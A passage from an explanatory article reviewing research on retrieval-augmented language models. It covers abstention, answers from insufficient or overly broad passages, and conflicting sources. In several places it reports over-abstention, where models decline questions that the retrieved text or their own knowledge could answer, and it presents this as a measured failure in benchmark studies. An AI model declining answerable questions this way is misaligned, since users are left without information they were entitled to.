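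Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. The first rate is for all the questions, but the second is only for those whose passages were insufficient, and these may well be harder. The passages themselves therefore probably account for only part of the increase.

Another small model, Mistral 7B, gave fewer wrong answers to the same questions when it had documents. Its rate of wrong answers fell from 63.6% to 59.4% on Musique and from 60.4% to 44.2% on HotPotQA. Without documents, Mistral had abstained on only 30% of the Musique questions and 8% of the HotPotQA ones, so there were few abstentions for retrieval to turn into wrong answers. Retrieval seems most likely to add wrong answers when a model would otherwise have abstained.

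### Right answers from insufficient context

On the three datasets, the larger models correctly answered roughly 35 to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Making a system abstain from all such questions would be simple, but it would also withhold these correct answers.

Sometimes the model already knew the answer. But many correct answers remained after the researchers removed the questions that models could answer without documents, and a closer look at the cases turned up several other reasons:

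- **Guessing from few options.** A yes-or-no question gives a guess a 50% chance.
- **Filling a gap from memory.** One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The passages listed the film's actresses but not their other roles. A model that knew the series could supply the rest.
- **Inferring an unstated link.** The passages described *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* as a video game and identified Walt Disney as a voice of Mickey Mouse. To say who first voiced the series' main character, the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.
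- **Choosing the intended meaning.** A question about the spouse of "a cast member" could refer to many people, and the model happened to pick the right one.

Some cases were also mistakes by the automatic labeller or by the model that marked the answers.

These reasons aren't equally reassuring. A model that fills a gap from memory is using real knowledge, but one that guesses correctly on a yes-or-no question would get about half of similar questions wrong.

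Joren and colleagues argue in their slides that always abstaining when the context is insufficient would leave a lot of correct answers "on the table". On Musique, 55.4% of questions had insufficient context, and GPT-4o answered 61.4% of those correctly. Abstaining on them would lose 34 correct answers per 100 questions in the dataset and prevent at most 21 wrong ones. That isn't worthwhile if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. If it does nine times as much harm, as in the earlier scoring example, abstaining could easily be worth it. The case for abstaining is even stronger in the hand-labelled cases, where Gemini 1.5 Pro would have lost five correct answers and avoided 21 wrong ones.

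### Combining confidence with sufficiency

Joren and colleagues' remedy, selective generation, uses the sufficiency label as one piece of evidence instead of a veto. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the question and the system estimates its confidence. With open models, the system collects 20 answers and asks the model several times whether each is correct. This would be expensive with commercial models, so they instead give their two most likely answers with a probability for each.
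2. A smaller and cheaper model labels the context as sufficient or insufficient.
3. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to answers that someone has already marked, combines the two signals into an estimate of whether the answer is wrong.
4. The system shows the answer if the estimate passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

Turned around to give the chance of being right, the formula is:

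P(right) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁ × confidence + *w*₂ × sufficiency

Sufficiency is 1 or 0, and fitting the formula determines *b*, *w*₁ and *w*₂. With invented values of −3, 4 and 1.5, and a threshold of 60%, it would work like this:

| Confidence | Context | *z* | Chance of being right | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | Sufficient | 1.7 | 85% | Answer |
| 80% | Insufficient | 0.2 | 55% | Abstain |
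| 95% | Insufficient | 0.8 | 69% | Answer |

The same confidence leads to different decisions in the first two rows. In the third, the model is confident enough to answer from memory even though the passages don't contain enough information to answer the question.

Raising the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions but get a larger share of them right. Where adding the sufficiency label helped, it improved accuracy on the answered questions by 2 to 10% over a version that used only confidence and answered the same share of questions. With Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotPotQA, the gain was over 5% when the system answered about 70% of the questions. With Gemma on Musique, there was no gain. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, and the sufficiency label's weight in the fitted formula was zero.

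The cheaper labeller can't read long contexts, so it checks pieces of 1,600 tokens and calls the whole context sufficient if any one piece is. This could cause errors on complex questions that need information from several pieces. For example, if one piece contains the time limit for oral leases and another contains the date from which it runs, the labeller would call the context insufficient, even though the two pieces together may be enough.

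This approach has the advantage of leaving the answering model unchanged. Joren and colleagues also tried training Mistral to abstain, using 2,000 examples, 400 of which had "I don't know" as the answer. When all 400 were questions with insufficient context, the trained model abstained on 2.2% of the Musique questions, down from 11.8% before training, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Training on the other 1,600 examples had apparently made it more likely to answer.

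### Useless passages can also cause abstention

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that useless passages can make a model abstain on questions it could have answered from memory, which is called over-abstention. More caution is therefore not an obvious cure, since retrieved documents don't always make models bolder.

They tested small open models, from the Llama family in English and the Qwen family in Chinese, on short factual questions. They controlled how many of the passages were helpful and chose useless ones that resembled the question closely. They measured confidence by asking each question 16 times and taking the share of answers that agreed, and they scored it with the Brier score:

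Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an answer with 90% confidence adds 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Lower scores are better.

| Passages | Llama, English | Qwen, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| 10 useless | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| 1 helpful, 9 useless | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| 5 helpful, 5 useless | 0.010 | 0.150 |
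| 1 helpful, 19 useless | 0.028 | 0.075 |

One helpful passage greatly improved the Brier score, even when the other 19 were useless. With only useless passages, scores were worse than with no passages. Zhou and colleagues conclude that having a helpful passage matters most for calibration. Part of the improvement comes from accuracy, though, because a model that copies the right answer every time gets a perfect Brier score without judging any difficult cases. The score also excludes abstentions.

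Without any passages, Qwen-2.5-7B never abstained on the questions it could usually answer from memory, and it got 22% of them wrong. With ten useless passages, it abstained on 35.5% of the same questions and got another 50% wrong. With one helpful passage among nine useless ones, it never abstained and got only about 1% wrong. The useless passages therefore caused both more wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions. Only about half of the model's abstentions were on questions it couldn't have answered from memory.

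Training the model to say "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge raised over-abstention from 35.5% to 67.8% when it was given ten useless passages. Training with useless passages in the examples reduced the rate to 27.0%. But that version also abstained on 17.1% of the familiar questions when a helpful passage was present, which the original model had never done.

Zhou and colleagues got better results by comparing the model's uncertainty with and without the documents. If uncertainty is already low without them, the system uses the answer from memory. If the documents change the uncertainty enough to suggest that they helped, the system uses the answer based on them. Abstaining is an option only when neither source seems adequate. For the version trained on useless passages, this method cut over-abstention to 17.6%, from 46.2% with a simple confidence threshold. The test used only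 contexts with ten useless passages, so it doesn't show how well the method works when search results are better.

*MuninAI* (2026), which describes a document assistant for research groups, reports over-abstention in newer models too. Adding five retrieved abstracts raised Qwen3.6's abstention rate from 22.6% to 74.9% and Qwen3.8's from 4.0% to 49.8%, and both models scored worse than they had without documents. When the search missed the right paper, the models treated the abstracts as the only permitted source and didn't try to answer from memory.

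These results seem to contradict those of Joren and colleagues, whose models abstained less with documents, but the models differed in how often they abstained without documents. Adding documents can hardly reduce abstention in a model that almost never abstains, or increase it in one that always does. The prompts also matter, because a model told to rely on the documents should abstain when they lack the answer.

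### Recognising that a fact is missing

Abstaining more often is an improvement if the model doesn't have the answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 27 language models and questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The models could search the game's wiki only as it stood on 31 March 2025. The answers to 300 of the questions appeared only on pages created later, so the models couldn't find them by searching and, in most cases, couldn't have learned them in training.

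One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The correct answer is 4. The wiki had no page on this item before July 2025, and the retrieved passages covered only the leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B stated that copper horse armour wasn't a recognised item and provided 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without retrieval, gave 8.

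Qwen's response is a premise denial, in which a model rejects a true assumption because it has no record of it. This could easily happen in law. If a legislature passed a tenant protection last month and the system's documents are older, a model might tell a tenant who asks about it that no such protection exists. She might find that more convincing than an invented detail because it sounds like a correction.

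Without retrieval, the models acknowledged that they lacked the answer for 17.1% of these questions on average. One search raised that to 56.4%. Related passages can therefore make current models more likely to acknowledge that they lack the answer, a better result than the older studies suggest. Even then, the models failed to do so in over 40% of cases.

When models could request up to two more rounds of retrieval, the average fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B abstained after one search on a question about an unfamiliar creature, the Sulfur Cube. After further searches, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and used that to answer. Thakur and colleagues can't say whether the extra passages or the instructions for requesting them caused the overall decline.

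Larger models answered more questions correctly, but neither size nor release date predicted how well a model recognised that information was missing. Twenty of the 27 models have downloadable weights, so these findings may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

### What caution costs

In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake in 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025. They wrote 54 questions about fictional companies, products and people so that models couldn't answer from memory. Each question came with passages that contained the answer and others that only looked related. They created 54 unanswerable versions by removing the passages that contained the answer, and added six questions with contradictory or cut-off passages. They told the models to say so if they couldn't answer from the documents.

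The table gives the English results for some of the models.

| Model | Abstained when it should have | Abstained when it had the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 22% |

Most of these models handled missing evidence much better than the 2024 models in Joren and colleagues' study, although the explicit instruction and the fictional subjects probably made the task easier. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most cautious. It made two fewer mistakes than GPT-5 on the 60 questions where it should have abstained, but withheld answers to 15 more of the 54 questions it could have answered. If GPT-5's answers to those 15 were all correct, Claude's extra caution would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did at least 7.5 times as much harm as a correct one did good. That could be true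 of the tenant's deadline but not of most office questions.

The numbers are small, and Claude's over-abstention rate was only 15% in Japanese, the original language of the questions. Over-abstention also doesn't always come from caution. Llama 3.1 8B was the worst of the five models at recognising missing evidence, yet it often abstained when the text contained the answer, which Itai and colleagues attribute to weak reasoning. Nearly all the models also struggled when given a large table in shuffled pieces, often abstaining even though the pieces together contained the answer.

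Tests that report only accuracy can hide this problem. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) traced a commercial retrieval product's failures in pilot runs and found that in a third of them, the product declined to answer even though the retrieved text contained the answer, so better search would not have fixed them.

Some systems try to make models more cautious by giving them a measure of their own uncertainty. *I Don't Know* (Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum, 2026) introduces one called CERTA, which measures the similarity between embeddings of the question, the context and the answer. The simplest version only tells the model to be honest about its certainty. The second adds the similarity between question and context to the prompt. The third has the model draft an answer, averages the similarities between all three texts, then shows the model that average and asks it to answer again.

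A test of CERTA used 30 multiple-choice questions about facts, personal preferences, contested opinions and morals, each with a relevant, an incomplete and an irrelevant passage. "I don't know" was always an option. With incomplete passages, GPT-4.1 gave a definite answer to 19 of the 30 questions under an ordinary prompt, and to 6 with CERTA's second version. The second version also reduced definite answers when the passages were relevant, from 22 to 12.

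Whether that second drop is a problem depends on the question. "I don't know" is a good response when someone asks whether slapstick is better than witty jokes, but a poor one when someone asks a factual question that the passage answers. Di Scala and colleagues consider the added caution mostly appropriate, and they found that the simplest version, with no similarity scores, was enough to make the model suitably careful.

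The similarity scores are a weak guide to whether the retrieved text contains the answer. They tended to be around 0.5, because only identical texts score 1, and a passage can be similar to a question without answering it. For example, the passage on mistyped addresses is similar to the question about room 404.

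## Retrieved text that answers too broadly

Some passages lack the exact answer but narrow it down. If a user asks which disease lovastatin treats, a search might find a page that mentions hyperlipidemia, a high level of fats in the blood. The page is accurate and relevant, but hyperlipidemia is a family of conditions, and the right answer may be one inherited form of it. The tenant would have the same problem with a page that gives the time limits for contract claims as two to six years.

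Joren and colleagues count pages that answer too broadly as insufficient context, along with pages that contain no part of the answer. *CLADE* ("category-level answering from deficient evidence"; Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) treats them as a separate case. The missing detail may be recoverable, because a disease catalogue can turn the family name into a short list of candidates. But the family name can also make a model answer when it would otherwise have abstained.

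### Drug questions with an option to abstain

The questions came from PrimeKG, a database that links drugs to the diseases they treat and to those that make them unsafe to take. The disease families came from MONDO, an ontology, which here means a catalogue that links each disease to the broader families above it. Rayeed and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles and research abstracts about each drug and sorted the text into three types:

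- **Named:** it contains the exact disease or a synonym.
- **Family-only:** it omits the disease but contains a family one or two levels above it.
- **Silent:** it describes the drug but contains neither.

Of 3,444 drug facts, 22.5% had named text, 13.3% family-only text and 64.2% silent text.

The researchers wrote 856 multiple-choice questions, each with five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell". For the wrong options, they used diseases closely related to the right answer where they could, because the name of a disease family can't rule those out. The main analysis uses the 481 questions whose wrong options were all closely related diseases. The table gives the results for three small open models from 2024, in percent.

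| Model | Page | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Named | 71.7 | 3.8 | 24.5 |
| | Family-only | 26.5 | 18.1 | 55.3 |
| | Silent | 13.8 | 2.5 | 83.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Named | 77.4 | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| | Family-only | 37.2 | 44.7 | 18.1 |
| | Silent | 30.6 | 24.4 | 45.0 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | Named | 72.6 | 7.5 | 19.8 |
| | Family-only | 30.2 | 26.5 | 43.3 |
| | Silent | 15.0 | 10.0 | 75.0 |

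With family-only pages, Qwen's abstentions fell from 83.8% to 55.3% of questions, and its wrong answers rose from 2.5% to 18.1%. When the models answered from family-only pages, they were right only 45 to 59% of the time, compared with 84 to 95% for named pages.

However, the three groups contain different questions, and some may be harder than others. Rayeed and colleagues therefore also asked every question without a page and measured how much the page changed the result.

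| Model | Abstained, silent group: without → with page | Abstained, family-only group: without → with page | Difference between the two changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.4 → 83.8 | 32.1 → 55.3 | −1.1 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.2 → 45.0 | 6.5 → 18.1 | −22.1 points |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 47.5 → 75.0 | 34.0 → 43.3 | −18.2 points |

Both types of page made the models more cautious than they were with no page. In OLMo and Granite, family-only pages had a much smaller effect than silent ones. In Qwen, the effects were nearly equal, so Qwen's fall from 83.8% to 55.3% mostly reflects the different questions.

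Averaged over the three models, family-only pages raised abstention by 13.8 points less than silent pages did. Both types of page reduced wrong answers, but family-only pages reduced them by 7.7 points less. A page that was too broad was therefore safer than no page, but less safe than a page with nothing relevant.

*The RAT* (2026) reports a similar pattern on HotpotQA, where each question needs two documents. Models abstained most when the search found neither document, less when it found one, and least when it found both. They also gave more correct answers as the search improved.

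### Changing only the disease name

In a second experiment, Rayeed and colleagues kept the questions the same and edited the pages. They took 130 questions with named pages and made two new versions of each page. In one, they replaced the disease's name with the name of its family, so "familial hyperlipidemia" became "hyperlipidemia". In the other, they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. Neither version contained the answer.

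On average, the models abstained 17.4 percentage points less often when the family name was kept than when the sentence was removed. All three showed the effect, including Qwen, which abstained 43.8% of the time with the family name and 70.0% without the sentence. This is the study's best evidence that the family name itself makes models more willing to answer.

The effect also appeared outside medicine, in a test about which species eat, parasitise or pollinate which others. Silent pages raised abstention by 12.1 points, while family-only pages lowered it by 2.3 points. For example, according to one page, American painted lady butterfly caterpillars feed on plants of the genus *Antennaria*. All five answer options were species in that genus, so the page ruled out none of them. OLMo and Granite had abstained without the page, but each picked a wrong species when given it.

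The size of the family also seems to matter. In the drug questions, abstention rates on family-only and silent pages differed by 17 to 18 points for families of up to 20 diseases, but for larger families they differed by only 6.5 points, which could be chance. A short list of possibilities may make a question look easier to answer than it is.

### When the extra answers are worth having

Models are sometimes right when they answer instead of abstaining, so the value of answering depends on how much harm an error does. The table shows Qwen's score per 100 questions, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of 1 or 3 points for a wrong answer.

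| Page | Correct | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent | 13.8 | 2.5 | 11.3 | 6.3 |
| Family-only | 26.5 | 18.1 | 8.4 | −27.8 |
| Edited: sentence deleted | 26.9 | 3.1 | 23.8 | 17.6 |
| Edited: family name kept | 46.2 | 10.0 | 36.2 | 16.2 |

In the first two rows, the extra answers lower the score even at a penalty of 1, because fewer than half of them are right. But those rows compare different questions, so they only illustrate how the scoring works.

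In the fairer comparison that the edited pages allow, keeping the family name gave Qwen 25 more correct answers and nine more wrong ones over the 130 questions. At a penalty of 1, this is a clear gain. At a penalty of 3, it is a slight loss, because an answer needs a 75% chance of being right to be worth giving, and only 74% of the extra answers were right. With so few questions, that slight loss could easily have been a gain. At a penalty of 9, which may be closer to the harm of a wrong diagnosis or a missed deadline, the extra answers would be a clear loss.

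The edited pages probably also make guessing look better than it would be with real family-only pages, because their questions were about better-known facts. In the main analysis, Qwen answered 60% of the questions in the named group correctly without any page, but only 35% of those in the family-only group. At least 24 of the 130 questions also had an unrelated disease among the wrong options, which a model could rule out using the family name.

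### Confidence, size and instructions

Showing an answer only when the model's confidence is high works poorly with family-only pages. The AUROC of the models' token probabilities was 0.59 to 0.72 for these pages, compared with 0.73 to 0.87 for named pages. In the models with at least 7 billion parameters, average confidence in a wrong answer was 77% to 99%.

The researchers illustrate this with the antibiotic moxifloxacin. The retrieved page mentioned only pneumonia, while the database's answer was *Klebsiella* pneumonia. None of the five models abstained. Two picked Legionnaires' disease and three picked pneumonia caused by gram-negative bacteria, one of them with 100% confidence. All five answers counted as wrong, but moxifloxacin does treat Legionnaires' disease, which the database omits, and *Klebsiella* is a gram-negative bacterium. The study's error rates are therefore somewhat too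 high. But the page gave the models no basis for choosing one type of pneumonia over another, so their answers were ungrounded whether or not they were true.

Increasing the model size from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters didn't help much either. When Qwen2.5 answered from family-only pages, it was right 38% of the time at 0.5 billion parameters, 59% at 7 billion and 58% at 14 billion. The 14B model's errors show that it guesses on these questions, but not that the family name causes the guessing, because family-only and silent pages changed its abstention rate by similar amounts. The same was true of the 7B model.

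Finally, the researchers added a sentence telling the models to choose "Not enough information to tell" if the passage named only a broad category of diseases. Abstention rose by 15.2 points with family-only pages, but also by 14.0 points with silent pages and 9.1 points with named pages. With named pages, correct answers fell by 6.3 points. OLMo abstained much more often with every type of page, while Granite hardly changed. Overall, the instruction made the models abstain more often but did not make them better at recognising when a page named only a broad category.

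An instruction worked far better in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, which used three-part questions and reference material that covered only some of the parts. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts. When told to answer only from the material and to say what the material didn't cover, it made none. The same instruction reduced Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 90% to 6%.

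The difference may be that a missing part is easy to notice, as when a page doesn't address the question at all. The remaining errors were more like those in *CLADE*. For instance, the material gave 6.5 as the English test score that most programmes require, and a model answered that "the score needed is 6.5". According to a stricter automatic judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 still added unsupported claims to 17% of the parts that the material did cover.

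### Looking up the family

If a page gives only the family, a system could look up its members in the ontology. Rayeed and colleagues tested this on 410 drug facts with family-only text. It takes three steps:

1. **Find the right family on the page.** This is the hardest step, because a typical Wikipedia article on a drug mentions five disease families, some of them side effects or conditions that often occur alongside the one it treats. When a program combined the members of every family on the page, it got a usable list containing the answer for only 19.8% of the facts. When Qwen2.5 7B picked one family, its list contained the answer for 30.0%. The best possible choice among the families it could pick from would have reached 50.0%.
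2. **List the family's members.** This works well. Given the right family, the list had a median of 14 diseases and contained the answer 98.5% of the time.
3. **Choose one disease.** Even with the right family's list, Qwen picked a correct disease only 35.9% of the time. A rule that ignored the drug and always picked the disease with the most research abstracts did better, at 46.8%.

The best automatic combination of these steps found a correct disease for 26.8% of the facts, so a system that always gave its top choice would be wrong far more often than right. Rayeed and colleagues instead suggest showing the user the whole list unless one candidate clearly leads. The tenant would similarly see the limits for each type of agreement, which would also show her which detail she had left out.

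A system first has to recognise that the page is too broad, which is hard. The researchers could sort the pages because they knew the answers, but a working system doesn't know them. *StepGap* (2026) tests an automatic evidence checker. Of the 13 errors the checker missed, six involved evidence at the wrong level of detail, such as a year when the question asked for a full date of birth.

### Giving a broad answer on purpose

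Rayeed and colleagues also asked 120 of the questions without answer options. With family-only pages, no model named the exact disease, and 17.5% to 45.0% of the answers gave the family. The researchers count giving the family as another form of the same failure, because the prompt told the models to say there wasn't enough information if the passage didn't identify the disease.

Marking a broad answer wrong seems too strict outside the test. "Lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia" is true, the page supports it, and it is all that many users want to know. It becomes a problem only if someone who needs the subtype takes it for a complete answer. A better response would say that lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia and add that the page doesn't specify the subtype.

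Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained models to give broader answers when they were unsure of the details. They asked each model 20 times when and where famous people were born and died. The training target was the most specific answer that at least 16 of the responses agreed on. If a model gave many different dates for Einstein's birth, all in 1879, the target was "1879". If the responses had too little in common, the target was "I don't know".

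Their scoring rewards detail as well as accuracy. A wrong answer scores −1, an abstention 0, and a correct date:

score = log(1,000 / *w*) / log(1,000 / *w*₀)

Here *w* is the length in years of the period the answer covers, and *w*₀ is one day (1/365 of a year). A correct exact date scores 1, a correct year 0.54 and a correct decade 0.36. An exact date with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of 2*p* − 1, so a model that is certain of the year should add the day and month only if it is more than 77% sure of them.

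Training raised the average score for dates by between 0.18 and 0.77 in all four models, which ranged from 1.2 to 31 billion parameters. The models answered from memory, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same training would help with retrieved pages that are too broad.

### Evidence from larger models

The largest model in *CLADE* has 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Studies of larger models have tested related problems, but not this exact one.

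*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro et al., 2025) altered answerable questions and passages to create six kinds of flaw. The hardest kind for models was a mismatch in the level of detail, such as asking for a city's average income when the passage gives only two people's salaries. The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 31.1% on this kind, whereas models scored 76 to 98% when the information was missing.

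But a model got credit only if it declined for the right reason, chosen from a list. In the moderately difficult cases, Claude 4 Sonnet chose the right reason 25% of the time and "missing information" about half the time. It usually declined, but often for the wrong reason, which suggests that larger models also have trouble telling a passage that is too broad from one that lacks the information. A system would need to make that distinction before consulting an ontology. Letting the model reason for longer changed its refusal score by less than one point.

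*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) looked at what six models retrieved for unanswerable questions, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. The models included OpenAI's o4-mini and two much larger open models, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B. They correctly abstained only 16 to 20% of the time when all the retrieved evidence seemed to support an answer, compared with 89 to 99% when it all indicated that the question had no answer.

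That gap is much larger than the one in *CLADE*, but these groups also contain different questions, and the supporting evidence was misleading rather than too broad. Turning search on barely changed how often the larger models abstained correctly overall. The rate fell from 52.3% to 49.2% for o4-mini and rose from 50.0% to 50.5% for Kimi-K2. An instruction to consider abstaining raised the average for the six models from 50.2% to 60.2%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

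## Sources that disagree

A search can also return pages that give different definite answers. The tenant might find one page that gives her six years to sue and another that gives her four. Such conflicts are common. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which searches returned contradictory evidence for a quarter of the questions, even though the questions were unambiguous.

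### Why the pages differ

When pages disagree, the right answer depends on why. They may describe different people or things with the same name, a fact may have changed, or one page may be wrong.

| Cause | Question | What the pages give | Good answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared name | When was Michael Jordan born? | 1963 and 1956 | Both: 1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for the professor |
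| Changed fact | How many people have visited the International Space Station? | 244, 258 and 279 | 279, the newest figure, with its date |
| False source | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | 4 April and 30 May 2017 | 4 April only |

These cases are hard for a model to tell apart because the context always contains several values that fit the same place in the answer. After "Michael Jordan was born in", both "1963" and "1956" are likely continuations. The model has to use clues such as a middle initial or a publication date to infer why the pages differ. Treating one kind of disagreement as another creates a new error. Choosing the newest page about Michael Jordan leaves out one of the men, and listing both *Prison Break* dates repeats a false one (30 May was the date of the last episode).

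The tenant's two pages might differ because they cover different types of lease, because the legislature changed the limit, or because one page is wrong.

### A test that mixes shared names and false sources

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built a test called RAMDocs in which a model can't apply the same remedy every time. They took 500 questions about shared names from an earlier dataset, AmbigDocs, and prepared the passages for each question in four steps:

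1. They kept between one and three of the correct answers.
2. They searched the web for passages of up to 100 words, and kept one to three that supported each answer.
3. They added up to two false passages, made by replacing the correct answer in a real passage with a plausible wrong one.
4. They added up to two irrelevant or low-quality passages.

Each question has an average of 2.2 correct answers and 5.5 passages, 3.8 of which support a correct answer. A response scores only if it includes every correct answer and no false one. For example, if the correct birth years are 1963 and 1956, and a false passage says that the basketball player was born in 1998, a response scores zero if it gives only 1963 or if it gives all three years.

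The table shows the percentage of questions that three models from 2024 got right.

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No passages | 5.8 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| All passages in one prompt | 32.6 | 20.6 | 25.0 |
| Astute RAG | 31.8 | 20.8 | 13.0 |
| Debate | 34.4 | 26.4 | 28.0 |

Astute RAG, an earlier method, sorts the passages and the model's own knowledge into internally consistent groups, then answers from the most reliable group. With GPT-4o mini, always picking one side raised accuracy from 21% to 34% on FaithEval, where passages conflict but only one answer is correct, but cut it from 51.5% to 15% on AmbigDocs, where several answers are correct.

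Wang and colleagues proposed the debate method in the last row. It gives each passage to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers from that passage alone. An aggregator then combines the answers and explains its reasoning. Each agent reads the combined answer and the explanation, and can keep or change its own answer. The process runs for up to three rounds and stops early if no agent changes its answer. In the Jordan example, the agents with 1963 and 1956 can both keep their answers, because the aggregator treats their passages as describing different men. The passage with 1998 describes the same man as the passage with 1963, and the aggregator drops 1998.

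Debate improved on the single prompt by 4 to 19 percentage points on FaithEval and AmbigDocs, but by only 2 to 6 points on RAMDocs. Llama's gain on RAMDocs was nine questions out of 500, which could be due to chance. Debate can also need 18 calls to the model instead of one when it runs for three rounds with five passages.

Reading each passage separately protects answers that few sources support. In a test with two correct answers, one passage supported the first answer and one to three supported the second. As the imbalance grew, accuracy with a single prompt fell by up to 8%, and debate reduced the drop. But adding up to three false passages cut accuracy by 46% with both the single prompt and Astute RAG. Debate also became less accurate, though it still did better than both.

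Conflicting sources are hard to resolve partly because a passage with a swapped answer reads as well as the original. If one passage gives 1963 and another gives 1998 in answer to the same question about a man, the model needs outside knowledge or a third source to choose between them, which more debate over the two passages can't supply.

Reading each passage separately also depends on extracting the right answer from each one. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapted the method to a mix of Chinese and English passages. The adapted version beat single prompts on passages written to a template but did worse on more natural text.

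### Conflicts in real search results

RAMDocs contains false passages by design, but such passages seem to be rare among the top results of a real search. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected Google results for 458 questions and asked trained annotators to classify any conflict among the results for each question. They found no conflict for 161 questions, several compatible answers for 115, conflicting opinions or research findings for 115, outdated information for 62 and misinformation for only five. They had chosen questions likely to cause conflicts, so these proportions don't describe searches in general.

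Sources can give different but compatible answers when a name is shared or a question can be read in more than one way. For example, who has the biggest airport depends on whether "biggest" refers to land or passengers. Sources can also offer conflicting opinions. If studies disagree about whether fasting helps people with diabetes, a good answer describes the disagreement without picking a side.

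Cattan and colleagues then tested whether models responded suitably to each type. The table shows the percentage of suitable responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) with reasoning.

| Type of conflict | Ordinary prompt | Model first predicts the type | Researchers supply the type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Several compatible answers | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated or false source | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
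| Conflicting opinions | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

With an ordinary prompt, the model usually gave only one of the conflicting opinions or strongly favoured one. Having it predict the type of conflict first doubled its score on these questions. This step made its answers slightly worse when there was no conflict, perhaps because it sometimes predicted a conflict anyway. Even the best of five models predicted the type correctly only 65% of the time.

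Giving the model the correct type of disagreement helped least when sources were outdated or false. A model given the information that one source is outdated must still identify which one.

The scores for compatible answers are much higher than those on RAMDocs, but the two tests measure different things. Cattan and colleagues had another model judge whether the response took a suitable form, and that model agreed with people 89% of the time. RAMDocs requires a complete list with no false entries, so a response in a suitable form can still fail by missing an answer.

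### When a passage contradicts the model's memory

A single passage can also conflict with what the model learned in training. To measure which one the model follows, researchers ask it a question without a passage, alter the answer in a real passage, and ask again with the altered passage in the context.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered the answers in retrieved documents for 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changed names slightly or absurdly, so "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene" or "Blob Lawnface".

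One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults. The original passage gave 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory.

| Dose in the passage | GPT-4o's answer |
| --- | --- |
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (original) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o rejected the most extreme dose but accepted one that was 50% too high, an error a reader is far more likely to miss. Across all the questions, models were less likely to follow a passage when its answer was further from their own, or when they had been more confident in their answer without the passage.

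GPT-4o followed the passage 61% of the time when its memory was right and the passage was wrong. Claude Opus, also from 2024, did so 31% of the time. When only the passage was right, both followed it in about 90% of cases, so Claude Opus was better at telling good passages from bad ones, not just less likely to follow passages in general.

Earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether models usually follow their memory or the passage they are given when the two conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes much of this disagreement to the quality of the altered text. In one study, which only swapped names in passages, models kept to their memory 47% of the time. In another, which used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, they followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper also cites a test of a newer model, GPT-5.2, in which plausible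 conflicting text cut accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7% on questions the model should have answered from memory.

### Outdated documents

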